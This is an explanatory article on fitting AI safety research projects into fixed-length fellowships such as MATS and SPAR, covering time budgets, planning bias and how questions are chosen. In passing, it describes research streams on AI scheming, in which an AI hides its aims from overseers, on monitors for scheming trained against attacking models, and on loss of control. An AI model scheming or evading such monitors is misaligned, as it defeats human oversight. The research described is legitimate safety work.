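# Scoping research projects to fit fixed-length fellowships and internships in AI safety

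## The programmes and what a term contains

A research fellowship in AI safety is a fixed period, usually two to four months, in which a newcomer to the field does research under the guidance of someone more experienced. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or the pursuit of goals their makers never intended. Technology companies run similar research internships, some of which now take on safety questions. In both, the organisers set the end date before most fellows have settled on a question, so the project has to fit the time available. Scoping a project means deciding what it will answer and produce, and what it will leave out, so that it fits.

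The junior researcher is called a fellow, although some programmes use scholar, mentee, intern or resident. The mentor is an experienced researcher, often at an AI company, university or research non-profit, who proposes or approves the project and then advises on it. Programme staff select applicants, handle money and administration, and in some programmes also supervise progress. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, employs research managers who meet most fellows and mentors every week and help with stalled projects and grant applications.

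### The main formats in 2026

MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) is a non-profit that runs its fellowship in Berkeley and London. MATS (2026) reported supporting more than 500 researchers since late 2021. Its fellows work in streams, each made up of one or more mentors and their fellows and following one research agenda. In 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year, and the length of the term, meaning the main programme before any extension, now depends on the season. The summer 2026 term lasted 12 weeks. The autumn term, MATS's first in that season, runs for 10 weeks, from 28 September to 4 December. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, the winter 2027 term goes back to 12 weeks, from 19 January to 10 April, at 40 hours a week. MATS will occasionally accept 20 hours from a very strong candidate with other commitments. Autumn fellows receive $5,000 a month to live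 on, plus housing and meals, and a further $8,000 a month for compute, meaning the rented processing power and paid access to commercial models that most experiments in this field need.

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is remote and part-time, and takes up a much smaller part of the week. Its spring 2026 round ran from 16 February to 16 May with more than 130 projects, which SPAR called the largest round of any AI safety research fellowship up to then. SPAR accepts a project if the mentor can scope it for three months at 5 to 20 hours a week from each fellow. Mentors give 2 to 10 hours a week, and the *Opportunities Board*, a job listing whose text is AI-generated, gives the same mentor hours for the autumn 2026 round. Projects have no standing compute allowance but can apply for grants of up to $30,000 towards research expenses. Fellows range from undergraduates to mid-career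 professionals, and many have never done research before.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs the Anthropic Fellows Program. Fellows work for four months on an empirical question that fits the company's research priorities. Anthropic expected fellows in the cohorts that began in May and July 2026 to work 40 hours a week. The company funds compute at about $15,000 a month. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and the next cohort starts in January.

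Internships at AI laboratories are an older format, and most are not about safety. Google DeepMind's *Student Researcher Program* takes bachelor's to doctoral students for 12 to 24 weeks, depending on the team and the student. They work in person with a host team at least four days a week. A separate Google internship for doctoral students, listed on a job board as *Research Scientist PhD Intern, 2026*, requires at least 13 weeks of full-time work over the summer. Microsoft's research internships last 12 weeks. Microsoft pairs interns with mentors and expects them to present their findings. One team at Microsoft Research in Redmond has recruited interns, also for 12 weeks, to work on the safety of large language models or on their use in computer security.

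| Programme | Length | Weekly hours | Mentor time | Compute budget | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 weeks (autumn 2026); 12 weeks (summer 2026) | 40 | At least 1 hour a week | $8,000 a month (autumn 2026) | Research plan and symposium presentation; in the empirical track also a paper, evaluation suite, software tool or technical report |
| SPAR | 3 months | 5–20 | 2–10 hours a week from each mentor | Grants of up to $30,000 a project, on application | Regular written reports; presentation at an online Demo Day |
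| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | 40 | Close mentorship from company researchers | About $15,000 a month | A public output, such as a paper |
| Google DeepMind Student Researcher | 12–24 weeks | At least 4 days | In person with a host team | — | A research project within the host team |
| Microsoft research internship | 12 weeks | — | Paired with mentors | — | Presentation of findings |

Some newer programmes are shorter still. The AI Alignment Foundation and its partner AE Studio began an eight-week, full-time, remote fellowship on 8 September 2026. According to AE Studio's *AIAF Fellowship 2026*, every team works towards a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much AI safety work first appears, and writes a paper only when the research supports one. The Pivotal Research Fellowship in London ran for nine weeks, from 29 June to 28 August, as announced in *Pivotal Research Fellowship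 applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026).

Total working hours differ widely between these programmes. A MATS fellow has a nominal 400 hours in autumn and had 480 in summer, while an Anthropic fellow has close to 700. A SPAR fellow who works five hours a week will put in about 65 hours in total, and one who works twenty will put in about 260, though several fellows often share a project. Allowances vary as widely. MATS's autumn allowance is roughly $18,000 over the ten weeks, and Anthropic's is about $60,000 over the four months. A project that needs many long training runs may therefore be feasible in one programme but not in another.

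Mentor time is the scarcest item in the table. At one hour a week over a ten-week term, a fellow works about 400 hours and gets ten with a senior researcher. Some MATS mentors give more than the minimum. At the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that seeks mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, two or three hours a week is not unusual. Another mentor, who supervises biosecurity projects, offers half an hour each on Mondays and Thursdays and warns applicants that he will not debug code. Most mentors also answer written questions within a day or so, but fellows still spend most of the week working without their mentor's help, so a project that needs expert decisions every day will stall.

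### One MATS term in order

Fellows are matched with mentors well before the term starts. Applicants first choose tracks, which are broad areas such as empirical research, theory or policy, and then apply to individual streams within them. Applicants and mentors rank each other, and a matching process gives each successful applicant a single offer. For winter 2027, MATS sends offers in early to mid-November for a start on 19 January, so a fellow knows the mentor and the research agenda about two months ahead. The project itself may still be undecided. For example, the mentors of an autumn 2026 stream on scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from its overseers, told applicants that they could not yet say exactly what the project would look like in September.

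Project choice takes up the first part of the term. Depending on the stream, the mentor sets the direction, offers a short list or lets the fellow propose a project. In a few streams, fellows try out candidate projects for about a week before committing. MATS says that fellows and mentors scope most projects together during the early weeks.

The first formal milestone is a written research plan, or in some past cohorts a project proposal. Fellows traditionally submit it about midway through the term. In the autumn 2026 term the midpoint is 30 October, after five weeks of work and with five left. Because the plan is due so late, it works better as a checkpoint than as a starting plan. The fellow has to write down what the question has become after several weeks of work, and the mentor and research manager can object while there is still time to act. MATS expects fellows to revise the plan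 as they gradually sharpen their questions and methods.

Fellows spend the weeks before and after that milestone on experiments. In the empirical track, the largest at MATS, they train models, train them further on narrower data, examine their internal states and measure what they do. Fellows in other tracks may build forecasts or mathematical models, or interview experts and contact manufacturers. A normal week includes at least one mentor meeting, a check-in with the research manager, and workshops, seminars and short talks by other fellows. MATS expects fellows to attend most organised events, which leaves less time for research. Mentors guide fellows closely at the start and less as the term goes on, because MATS wants fellows to become more independent.

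Near the end, fellows present their work to people from across the AI safety community at a symposium, in recent cohorts as a poster. Those who want to continue can then apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months. Admission depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the milestones from the main term. The extension starts about two weeks after the main programme closes.

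Because of that review, the plan and poster, which began as aids to the fellow's own thinking, become the evidence that anonymous reviewers use to decide whether the work continues. An ambitious project that has produced only half-built software by the tenth week may be going well, and the mentor may know it, but a reviewer has much less evidence to judge it by. Fellows who hope to continue therefore have a reason to choose projects that will give them something to show early.

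### Training researchers and producing research

The organisers of these programmes usually give two purposes, training people and producing research. MATS, which describes itself as an educational non-profit, aims to "find and train" talented people for a problem that it considers short of talent. In its largest track, it also scopes projects to yield concrete products by the end of the programme, for readers at AI companies, in governments and in the wider research community. Anthropic presents its fellowship as a way to speed up safety research and foster research talent. Its first call, in 2024, concentrated on helping mid-career technical professionals move into the field. SPAR offers fellows skills and experience, and mentors extra help with their own research. Corporate internships also aim to train people. Microsoft's *Undergraduate Research Internship*, for example, exists to develop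 talent for careers in computing research.

The case for training assumes that the field is short of capable researchers more than of ideas or money. If so, a term that produces a mediocre paper and a good researcher has gone well. The programmes' own records reflect this belief. MATS reports that about 80 per cent of its alumni now work directly on AI safety or security, and Anthropic reports that over 35 per cent of fellows from past cohorts went on to join the company full-time. Both organisations use these figures to attract applicants, and neither figure separates the effect of the programme from the effect of selecting people who were already likely to enter the field. The figures do show that much of the value lies in the people. Four months of shared work also gives a company an unusually thorough way to judge a possible employee.

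Mentors can struggle to pick a project that both produces a useful result and teaches the fellow to do research. If a mentor has a working codebase and a clear next experiment, handing that experiment to a fellow is the surest way to get a useful result in ten weeks, since the method is known and the mentor can answer most questions from memory. The fellow learns to execute well, but gets little practice in choosing a question or noticing that a question was bad. If the fellow chooses the question instead, they learn much more, but the risk is much greater. A newcomer can easily spend two weeks, a fifth of a MATS autumn term, on a problem that an expert would have dismissed in an afternoon.

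Training does not always favour the riskier, more independent project, however. Newcomers need something to show the next employer, and SPAR tells applicants that concrete work is a strong signal for future opportunities. In *Mentor*, a 2025 call for supervisors, SPAR made midterm and final reports mandatory so that both fellows and mentors would have legible outputs. A finished, modest project can thus do more for a career than a failure that taught more, which gives fellows as well as mentors a reason to prefer safe projects.

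Mentors disagree about what teaches best, so their streams are organised differently. In a MATS stream that develops automatic monitors for scheming, everyone works on a single shared project. The mentor recommends spending all working time on it because he believes people learn most that way, and he hopes that within a few weeks a fellow will understand the project better than he does. At the Alignment Research Center, most MATS fellows take on several projects, some have more than one mentor, and a typical fellow spends about a quarter of the time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work. These fellows see more of the field than those in the monitoring stream, but they have fewer hours for each project and need to choose smaller ones.

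## How much work fits in a term

A project's size is the amount of usable time it needs, and only size decides whether it fits the term. Usable time is what remains for research after the fellow has chosen the project, attended the programme's events, and written up and presented the results. Mentors sometimes call a project too big when they mean that it is too hard or too ambitious.

Difficulty is the chance that a capable fellow would fail even with plenty of time. Ambition is how much the project would establish if everything worked, and importance is how much the answer matters to others. Labelling 3,000 model transcripts by hand is easy but takes a lot of work, and a search for a short proof can be small but very difficult. Replicating a published safety result, which SPAR lists among its example projects, is seldom ambitious but may be important if other researchers rely on the result.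 A mentor who confuses these properties may respond to concerns about a project's size by choosing an easier or less important question that takes just as long.

How long a project takes also depends on who does the work. A mentor who wrote the code for an experiment might rerun it with a new model in two days, while a fellow who has never seen the code might need two weeks. A useful estimate is specific to the fellow, the mentor's available hours and the computing budget.

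### Usable time in full-time and part-time terms

In a full-time term of ten weeks, choosing the project might take one week. Workshops, seminars and meetings might take half a day a week, or another week in total, and writing and presenting a week and a half. That would leave 6.5 weeks, or 260 of the 400 nominal hours. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

Each deduction is easy to underestimate on its own. MATS's *Research Plan* (2024), the instructions for a milestone in that year's summer cohort, estimated that the plan alone would take five to eight hours, about one working day, and that some fellows might spend much longer. The poster and the paper take additional time. The lost time is also spread unevenly across the term. If the plan is due after five weeks, as in autumn 2026, the fellow then has roughly three usable weeks left, because most of the writing and presenting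 is still to come.

A part-time fellow has far less time. Twelve weeks at 5 to 20 hours a week is 60 to 240 hours, and taking off the same 35 per cent leaves 39 to 156 usable hours. The true figure at the low end is probably smaller, because some overhead, such as meetings, takes the same time however few hours a fellow works. SPAR generally expects mentors to hold a weekly team meeting and to see each fellow individually every week or two. If both meetings happen weekly and last an hour each, they take up two hours of a fellow's five-hour week.

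One advantage of part-time terms is that they spread the working hours over more calendar time. A part-time fellow loses very little working time to a training run that takes four days or an interviewee who takes two weeks to reply. Part-time terms therefore suit projects with a lot of waiting better than you would expect from their total hours.

### Why estimates run over

Knowing the usable time helps only if the fellow can also judge how long the project will take, and people are often bad at this. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave the best-known error the name "planning fallacy", in which people confidently expect their own project to go to plan even though they know that most similar projects have run late.

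The classic evidence comes from students in a position close to a fellow's. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo, all in the last semester of an honours thesis, when they would hand it in. The course coordinator recorded when they did. The 33 students in the main analysis predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. The other four had still not finished two semesters later, so the average understates the delay. Only 29.7 per cent of the students met their best estimate, and fewer than half finished by the date they had predicted "if everything went as poorly as it possibly could".

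Students who predicted later dates still tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. A fellow's estimates may therefore be a fair guide to which of two projects will take longer, even when both estimates are too short.

The same researchers also found the bias in shorter tasks, including ones with external deadlines. In one study, 62 students had school projects due in 12.9 days on average. They expected to finish in 5.9 days and took 11.0, and about four in five met the deadline. A fellowship is more like these projects than like the thesis, because the term ends whether or not the project is ready. A fellow who falls behind usually has to spend less time writing, run fewer experiments or check them less carefully.

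When Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a task, 71 per cent of their thoughts were plans for how the work would go, and 3 per cent were about possible obstacles. Predictions made this way leave out the failed runs and broken software that take up much of a real research schedule.

*How We Predict Time Usage* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) reviewed studies across many kinds of work and found no general tendency to underestimate how long tasks take. People often judged small tasks correctly or overestimated them. In software projects of at least 100 working hours, however, the median overrun was about 20 per cent. This result is more relevant to full-time fellows, whose projects take well over 100 hours, although commercial software is usually more predictable than research. The software figure is for the amount of work, while the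 thesis study measured finishing dates, a distinction drawn in *Self-regulation of time*. Finishing dates slip when other obligations intrude as well as when the work grows. A full-time fellow has fewer competing obligations, which is a reason to expect a smaller overrun than the thesis students' 64 per cent.

### Judging by similar projects

The usual remedy, which psychologists call the outside view, is to set the plan aside and ask how long similar projects took. In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a one-hour computer assignment due in one or two weeks. Some only predicted when they would finish. Others first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished, and a third group also described how that pattern might apply this time. Recall alone made little difference. In the third group, 60 per cent finished by the time they predicted and the average delay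 was 0.1 days, compared with 29 per cent and 1.3 days among those who only predicted.

However, their predictions were no more accurate, and were still typically off by nearly two days. The exercise only made students about as likely to finish early as late. A fellow with one project and one term can therefore use the outside view to make an estimate less biased, but will still be uncertain how long the project will take.

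Buehler supervised a later test, Friesdorf's (2020) doctoral dissertation *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, so it is not an independent replication. Friesdorf found that merely being aware of one's past lateness did not produce more cautious predictions. Listing similar past projects and when each was finished reduced the bias in three of four studies. In one of these, people who had only made a prediction finished 1.29 days later than they expected, and 44 per cent of them finished on time. Among people who compared past finishing dates with their own earlier expectations, 74 per cent finished on time. But they also reported finishing about a day earlier than the others, which Friesdorf had not expected, so the improvement may partly reflect faster work rather than better forecasting.

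There is weaker evidence that just listing reasons for pessimism corrects optimism. In *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) tried to replicate an experiment in which students corrected their optimism about an exam by writing down why they might do badly, but they could not reproduce the effect.

The mentor is the obvious source for the outside view, because a fellow has few comparable projects to recall. Buehler and colleagues found that observers, unlike the people doing a task, tended to overestimate how long it would take, which is the safer error when planning for a fixed term. A mentor who proposed the project may be less detached than those observers. Dates from old code repositories and meeting notes are better evidence than the mentor's memory. According to *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism*,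 people may underestimate future tasks because they misremember how long past ones took, and correcting those memories is one of the few interventions that have both improved accuracy and reduced bias. The comparison should include projects that earlier fellows abandoned, because a mentor who counts only published papers will conclude that such projects nearly always finish.

### A rule for choosing the size

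The remaining uncertainty calls for a margin, and a simple model gives an idea of how large it should be. Durations are lopsided. As Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen point out, a task that someone expects to take two hours can run six hours over but cannot finish six hours early. A common way to represent this is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows the familiar bell curve. Under it, a project is as likely to take at least twice its median time as to take half of it or less. The chance of finishing within the usable time is then

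P(T ≤ W) = Φ( ln(W / m) / s )

Here T is the time the project will actually take and W is the usable time, both in weeks. Half of all projects like this one would take longer than the median, m, and the spread, s, describes how widely durations vary around it. The natural logarithm is written ln, and the function Φ converts the result into a probability using the standard bell curve.

For W = 6.5 and m = 4, the ratio is 1.625 and its logarithm is about 0.49. Dividing by a spread of 0.5 gives 0.97, which corresponds to a probability of 83 per cent. With this spread, roughly two-thirds of such projects would take between 0.6 and 1.65 times the median, or about 2.4 to 6.6 weeks in this case. The 0.5 is an illustrative assumption, not a measurement of fellowship projects, so the table also includes a narrower and a wider spread.

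| Median duration (m) | Chance of finishing in 6.5 weeks, s = 0.5 | If s = 0.3 | If s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 weeks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 weeks | 70% | 81% | 63% |
| 4 weeks | 83% | 95% | 73% |
| 3.4 weeks | 90% | 98% | 79% |

Planning 6.5 weeks of work for 6.5 usable weeks is a mistake, because a project whose median duration equals the usable time has only an even chance of finishing on time, however widely the possible durations vary. A reasonable rule is to choose a project whose median is about 60 per cent of the usable time, or four weeks in this example. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a similar practice in project management, where managers plan around the duration they have a 50 per cent chance of meeting and budget for the one they have an 85 per cent chance of meeting. For a part-time fellow with 39 to 156 usable hours, the rule allows a median of about 24 to 96 hours,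 or three to twelve full working days.

The rule works only if m is a median, and a fellow's first estimate usually is not. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report a study in which software developers estimated a programming task and then explained what their estimate meant. For 37 per cent it was the time needed if nothing went wrong, for 27 per cent it was the most likely time, and for only 5 per cent it was a time they had an even chance of meeting. Another 22 per cent did not know. A mentor will learn more by asking "how much time would give you an even chance of finishing?" than by asking how long the project will take.

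Breaking the project into steps and adding up the estimates does not solve this problem, and it can make it worse. Slides from Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, describe a software project whose most likely step times add up to 200 hours. Once the chance of each step running far over is included, the median for the whole project is 250 hours, and the chance of finishing in 200 is below 10 per cent. A fellow who adds up optimistic times for data, training and analysis will underestimate the total for a similar reason, even if they remember every step.

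An estimate that isn't corrected for optimism quickly uses up the margin. Suppose a fellow estimates four weeks and is as optimistic as the thesis students, whose work took 1.64 times as long as they predicted. The true median is then about 6.5 weeks, and the chance of finishing drops from 83 per cent to about 50 per cent. With the 20 per cent overrun typical of larger software projects, the median is 4.8 weeks and the chance is 73 per cent. To get back to 83 per cent, the fellow would need a project that they estimate, without correction, at between two and a half and three and a third weeks. Many newcomers will find a project that small disappointing.

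The rule may make projects too small in some cases. It counts an unfinished project as a failure, but a fellow who is likely to get an extension, or whose mentor will carry on with the work, can reasonably accept a lower chance of finishing. A fellow who needs a finished paper for a job application should want a higher chance. Fellows also need less margin if they test the riskiest step early or can cut the project down halfway through the term.

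### Teams, theory and policy

Two fellows who share a project seldom finish it in half the time. Suppose a project would take one person eight weeks, and three of those weeks go to work that cannot be split, such as building the test environment that everything else runs in. Two fellows would need three weeks plus half of the remaining five, or 5.5 weeks. On the model above, the chance of finishing in 6.5 weeks rises from 34 per cent for one fellow to 63 per cent for two. If all the work could be split evenly, two fellows would have an 83 per cent chance.

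The 63 per cent figure is generous because it leaves out the time the fellows spend coordinating. Splitting a project into separate halves that must both succeed also adds risk. If each half has an 83 per cent chance of being ready and the delays are unrelated, both will be ready only about 70 per cent of the time. SPAR sets no strict upper limit on team size and allows between 5 and 100 hours of combined work a week on a project, but recommends that mentors not take on more fellows than they can realistically supervise. Whether a team's project fits in the usable time depends on the team's elapsed time, and the total of everyone's hours can be badly misleading.

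The rule fits theory questions much less well. A fellow trying to prove a conjecture has no meaningful median duration to estimate, because the conjecture may be false or the proof may be beyond anyone now working on it. The model assumes that every project finishes eventually. If the fellow has a 40 per cent chance of never settling the question, the chance of finishing is at most 60 per cent however short the median, and a four-week median among the solvable cases gives only 50 per cent.

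A fellow can scope a project by deciding in advance how long to spend on a question, rather than by estimating how long it will take to answer. For example, they might spend three weeks on a special case, or on working out why two known approaches fail, and then write up whatever they have found. Whether the attempt is worth three weeks depends on what could be learned if it failed.

A fellow can nearly always finish some version of a policy paper, but the work tends to expand until the deadline because no experimental result marks the end and there is always another regulation to read. The remedy is to decide on the output first, such as a 2,000-word memo on one provision of one law, and then estimate the hours.

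Counting hours is not enough for policy work, though, because other people control much of the schedule. Twelve interviews might take a fellow thirty hours, including preparation and notes, which is less than one full-time week. But if officials take three weeks to answer a request, a fellow who writes to them in the third week of a ten-week term will do the interviews in the sixth week or later. Scoping such a project therefore means checking both that the working hours fit the usable time and that the longest chain of waits fits the calendar.

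### How MATS assessed feasibility in 2024

MATS has built a less formal version of these checks into its milestones. For summer 2024, fellows had to write a research plan of about two to five pages. It covered the danger from advanced AI they hoped to reduce, how their project might reduce it, what could go wrong, and what they would do during the term and afterwards. MATS modelled the plan on its idea of a good application to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker that fellows could ask for money to continue their work.

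MATS published a 100-point rubric that gave up to 20 points for the account of the danger, up to 40 for the explanation of how the research would help, and up to 40 for planned activities and outputs. MATS wanted these activities and outputs to be specific, measurable, attainable, realistic and time-bounded. To judge whether a plan was attainable, MATS asked whether there was enough time, mentorship and computing money to complete it. To judge whether it was time-bounded, MATS looked for a tentative timeline and asked how it might change if the research did not succeed. The same test applied to all the hard cases above, since activities could range from training runs to mathematical proofs, policy analysis and interviews.

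These were sensible questions, but a fellow could answer them loosely. MATS did not require an estimate of duration or a probability of finishing, and a timeline with a task in every week can look thorough but leave no margin for delays. MATS also let fellows count the extension, where appropriate, when showing that the work was achievable, so a plan could earn the points without fitting the main term. The scores also mattered less than the mentor's assessment, which remained the main basis for deciding who continued.

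A fellow could make the timeline more informative by adding the median time for the remaining work and the usable time left. If the plan is due halfway through a ten-week term and about three usable weeks remain, the 60 per cent rule would allow a little under two weeks of further research.

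## Who chooses the question and when it is fixed

A fellow who settles on a question late can do much less after the halfway plan. Someone who spends three weeks looking for a question has used nearly a third of an autumn MATS term before starting to answer it.

Mentors handle the choice of question in four main ways. Some pitch a list of projects to fellows at the start of the term, and some put a whole stream on one project. SPAR's mentors write a proposal before anyone applies to it. In a few streams, the fellow designs the question with the mentor during the first week or two. Most of the evidence comes from pages that mentors write to attract applicants, so it shows what they intend more often than what happened.

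### A list pitched by mentors

The eleven researchers on MATS's *Anthropic* page share one application and choose projects with their fellows by a common procedure:

1. Mentors pitch projects at a session that Anthropic runs at the start of the programme. Fellows may pitch projects of their own.
2. Fellows get about a week to try projects out and de-risk them, which means cheaply testing the assumptions most likely to sink each one.
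3. Fellows submit their preferences.
4. From the second week, the stream assigns fellows to projects. Whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor, and other supervisors can join as co-mentors.

In the larger summer 2026 version, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the non-profit Redwood Research and other organisations pitched projects, according to MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* page. A fellow with five working days can hardly try more than two or three projects, so they have to reject most of them based on the pitch alone. Choosing a project also means choosing a supervisor, because the primary mentor makes the main decisions at key milestones.

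MATS says that fellows in this stream "frequently" receive funding and mentorship after the programme to complete their projects, and that this usually leads to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. MATS gives no numbers. If the claim is right, many of these projects are too big for the main term, even though fellows choose them quickly. That suits a fellow who expects an extension but not one who needs a finished result by the tenth week.

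Two Google DeepMind mentors give fellows less choice of question. On MATS's *David Lindner* page, Lindner, who works on detecting and preventing scheming, tells applicants, "you should not expect to work on your own research idea during MATS". He proposes the projects and puts fellows in teams of two or three. The mentors will probably present their list at a joint session, where fellows can suggest changes. Lindner gives general guidance each week and expects fellows to run experiments and settle the details fairly independently. In another version of the page, he also divides a twelve-week term into short sprints with regular deadlines. His colleague Roland Zimmermann gives applicants the same warning about their own ideas on MATS's *Roland S. Zimmermann (GDM stream)* page. Both mentors describe plans, and neither page includes results from past teams.

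Other mentors are more open to fellows' ideas. According to MATS, another Google DeepMind mentor proposes about five projects, chosen partly because they look tractable, but will also accept a fellow's idea if it is promising, well explained and close to the mentor's interests. Redwood Research's mentors assign projects by default but will listen to pitches. According to MATS's *Megan Kinniment* page, Kinniment offers a list of projects, talks through the options before deciding, and lets fellows suggest their own.

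### One project shared by a whole stream

Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for scheming, runs the monitoring stream in which every fellow works on the same project. He says on MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn* page that he will supervise no other research during the term. The fellows build black-box monitors, which look for signs of scheming in a model's actions and writing, without access to its internals. Each fellow takes a subproject, and all of them join two one-hour calls a week. Hobbhahn expects them to spend about 20 per cent of their time on conceptual work, such as deciding which techniques to try, and 80 per cent on building and running experiments. Some fellows from earlier terms may still be working on the project.

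This arrangement removes the search for a question, but the start is still slow. Hobbhahn reports that generating the data took substantial work at the beginning. He also reports "great initial success" with the monitors, though this is his own judgement in a text meant to recruit the next group. He aims to have a paper submitted to a leading machine-learning conference before the extension ends, so he too has planned for the work to run past the main term.

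Later fellows work in a direction that depends on earlier results. MATS says that in autumn 2026 the stream will most likely train attacking models and monitors against each other, and that the mentors were still training the monitors when they wrote the description. If that training goes badly, the fellows' project may change before they arrive.

A milder version of this arrangement fixes the direction and leaves the methods open. Asymmetric Security, a company that responds to cyberattacks, wants fellows to build tests of defensive skill from real incidents and promises them "significant tactical freedom". The company has a reason to choose the direction because, as MATS explains, the project depends on data that is not public.

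### A proposal fixed before fellows apply

SPAR mentors submit projects, SPAR advertises them, and fellows apply to specific projects. For the spring 2026 round, SPAR closed mentor applications on 30 November, took fellows' applications from 17 December to 14 January, and began on 16 February. Mentors wrote their proposals at least eleven weeks before anyone started work, and a question about what the newest models can do may be out of date by then.

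SPAR reduces the risk of a badly judged proposal by limiting what less experienced mentors may propose. According to SPAR, senior doctoral students, academics and laboratory staff can propose anything within its focus areas, but junior graduate students and MATS fellows have to stay close to their existing research. That makes them more likely to have done something similar before and to know how long it took.

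A fixed proposal can still leave the size of the project open. Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research offered a project on how countries could prepare for losing control of an AI system, for example by restricting where such systems are used and what they are permitted to do. The expected output, according to SPAR's project list, is a proof of concept for "one or more" critical infrastructure sectors, so a team could finish one sector and add another only if time allowed.

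Fellows who choose from fixed projects know what they are applying for, but they may not get the project they want. In autumn 2025, SPAR's most popular project drew 249 applications and its least popular drew five, and SPAR advises people to apply to many. SPAR also says, without giving a figure, that many mentors and fellows keep working together after the three months, which could mean that the work went well or that it was unfinished.

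### A question designed in the first weeks

Dewi Erwan, who runs the AI safety training organisation BlueDot Impact, gives fellows much more freedom. On his MATS page, *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*, he says he and the fellow will design the project together, spending one to two weeks deciding what to do and the rest of the term doing it. His fellows start companies or projects to bring people into the field, so the question may be which threat a new company should address. A fellow who takes that route should finish with a first strategy for recruiting co-founders and raising money. MATS launched the track recently, and Erwan describes only what he plans.

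Some theory mentors work similarly. According to MATS's *Abram Demski* page, Demski, who studies when people can justifiably trust AI systems, discusses his current research and the fellows' interests with them and aims to settle on a topic by the second week. The mentor of another theory stream, on estimating quantities by mathematical reasoning instead of random sampling, expects to spend the "first few weeks" finding projects that suit the fellows.

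The fullest account by a fellow is Boyd Kane's *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* (2026), which covers his time from January to March 2026 in Team Shard, a stream mentored by Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic. The team spent about five of the twelve weeks running small experiments and looking for a project that excited them. Kane's impression was that most other teams looked at one or two projects for no more than two weeks before getting to work.

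Five weeks of exploration leave about 4.3 of twelve weeks usable, after the previous section's deductions for events, writing and presenting. Under the 60 per cent rule, that is enough for a project with a median duration of about two and a half weeks. One week of exploration would leave 8.3 usable weeks, enough for a five-week project.

Despite the long exploration, Kane and his teammate submitted a paper to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, after the main term, and he was still strengthening the results during his extension. This is only one case, and Kane says he usually worked from about nine in the morning until eleven or midnight, with breaks, which other fellows told him was longer than average. A fellow who works 40 hours a week would have had much less working time left after the same five weeks of exploration.

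### The case for letting the mentor choose

Mentors are better placed than newcomers to judge how big a project is. *How (not) to choose a research project*, a guide for people new to research, says that beginners find it very difficult to work out what to do. Mentors may also know what other groups are doing. Kane says that without MATS he would have gone down two dead ends, because other people were already pursuing the same good ideas. But he learned this from other fellows over dinner, so a fellow can get some of this knowledge without letting a mentor choose the project.

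Mentors can also underestimate how long a project will take, as professional software developers often do. A mentor who pitches a project wants somebody to take it, so they are poorly placed to estimate its length. In *Tips to Make the Most Out of Your Project With Me*, a supervisor of student research projects admits to being "often just completely wrong" and warns that students may change topic entirely after several weeks. Even if mentors judge project size better than fellows, that only justifies having them check a fellow's proposal and cut it down, not write it themselves.

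Geodesic, an AI safety start-up, used outsiders' forecasts to choose projects for MARS, a research programme in Cambridge, England. Its mentors drafted nine proposals and used prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, to choose three. *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025) lists five measures of success, including a paper within nine months, acceptance at a top conference, and ten citations within a year of release. For each group of mentors, Geodesic picked the proposal with the highest average forecast.

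One trader pointed out that the averaging could reward a project that was unlikely to finish, because the forecasts for conference acceptance and citations applied only if the team produced a paper. Suppose project A has an 80 per cent chance of producing a paper, which would have a 50 per cent chance on each of the other two measures. Project B has only a 20 per cent chance of producing a paper, but that paper would be certain to succeed on both. B would average 73 per cent and A 60, although A is twice as likely to end in a conference paper. Geodesic accepted the point but thought such cases unlikely, because a small team could fairly easily produce a paper in nine months. That argument is weaker for a ten-week term. Geodesic announced the three chosen projects and locked the markets until it could check the results, so the experiment has not yet shown whether traders judge projects better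 than mentors do.

Letting the mentor choose the question also saves time. The table applies the model from the previous section, with a spread of 0.5, to a ten-week term.

| Weeks spent choosing | Usable weeks left | Largest median project under the 60 per cent rule | Chance of finishing a four-week project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 4.5 weeks | 90% |
| 1 | 6.5 | 3.9 weeks | 83% |
| 2 | 5.5 | 3.3 weeks | 74% |
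| 3 | 4.5 | 2.7 weeks | 59% |

A fellow loses seven percentage points in the first week of searching and fifteen in the third, so a short trial does much less harm than a long search. The table assumes that nothing from the search helps the chosen project, which is too pessimistic if the fellow spent that time running small experiments on it.

The objection is that fellows learn to choose questions only by choosing them. They will need the skill soon, because MATS (2026) expects fellows to work with high autonomy during the extension. But newcomers may need some experience before they benefit much from the practice. *Research Taste Exercises*, a guide to developing judgement about research problems, warns against trying to pick the perfect problem before doing any hands-on work, and recommends helping with someone else's project first. Arthur Conmy, who evaluates methods for studying models'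 internal workings, says on his MATS page that he finds it somewhat easier to steer a project than to teach someone to work fast from scratch. A fellow could therefore reasonably spend the main term on a mentor's question and choose their own for the extension.

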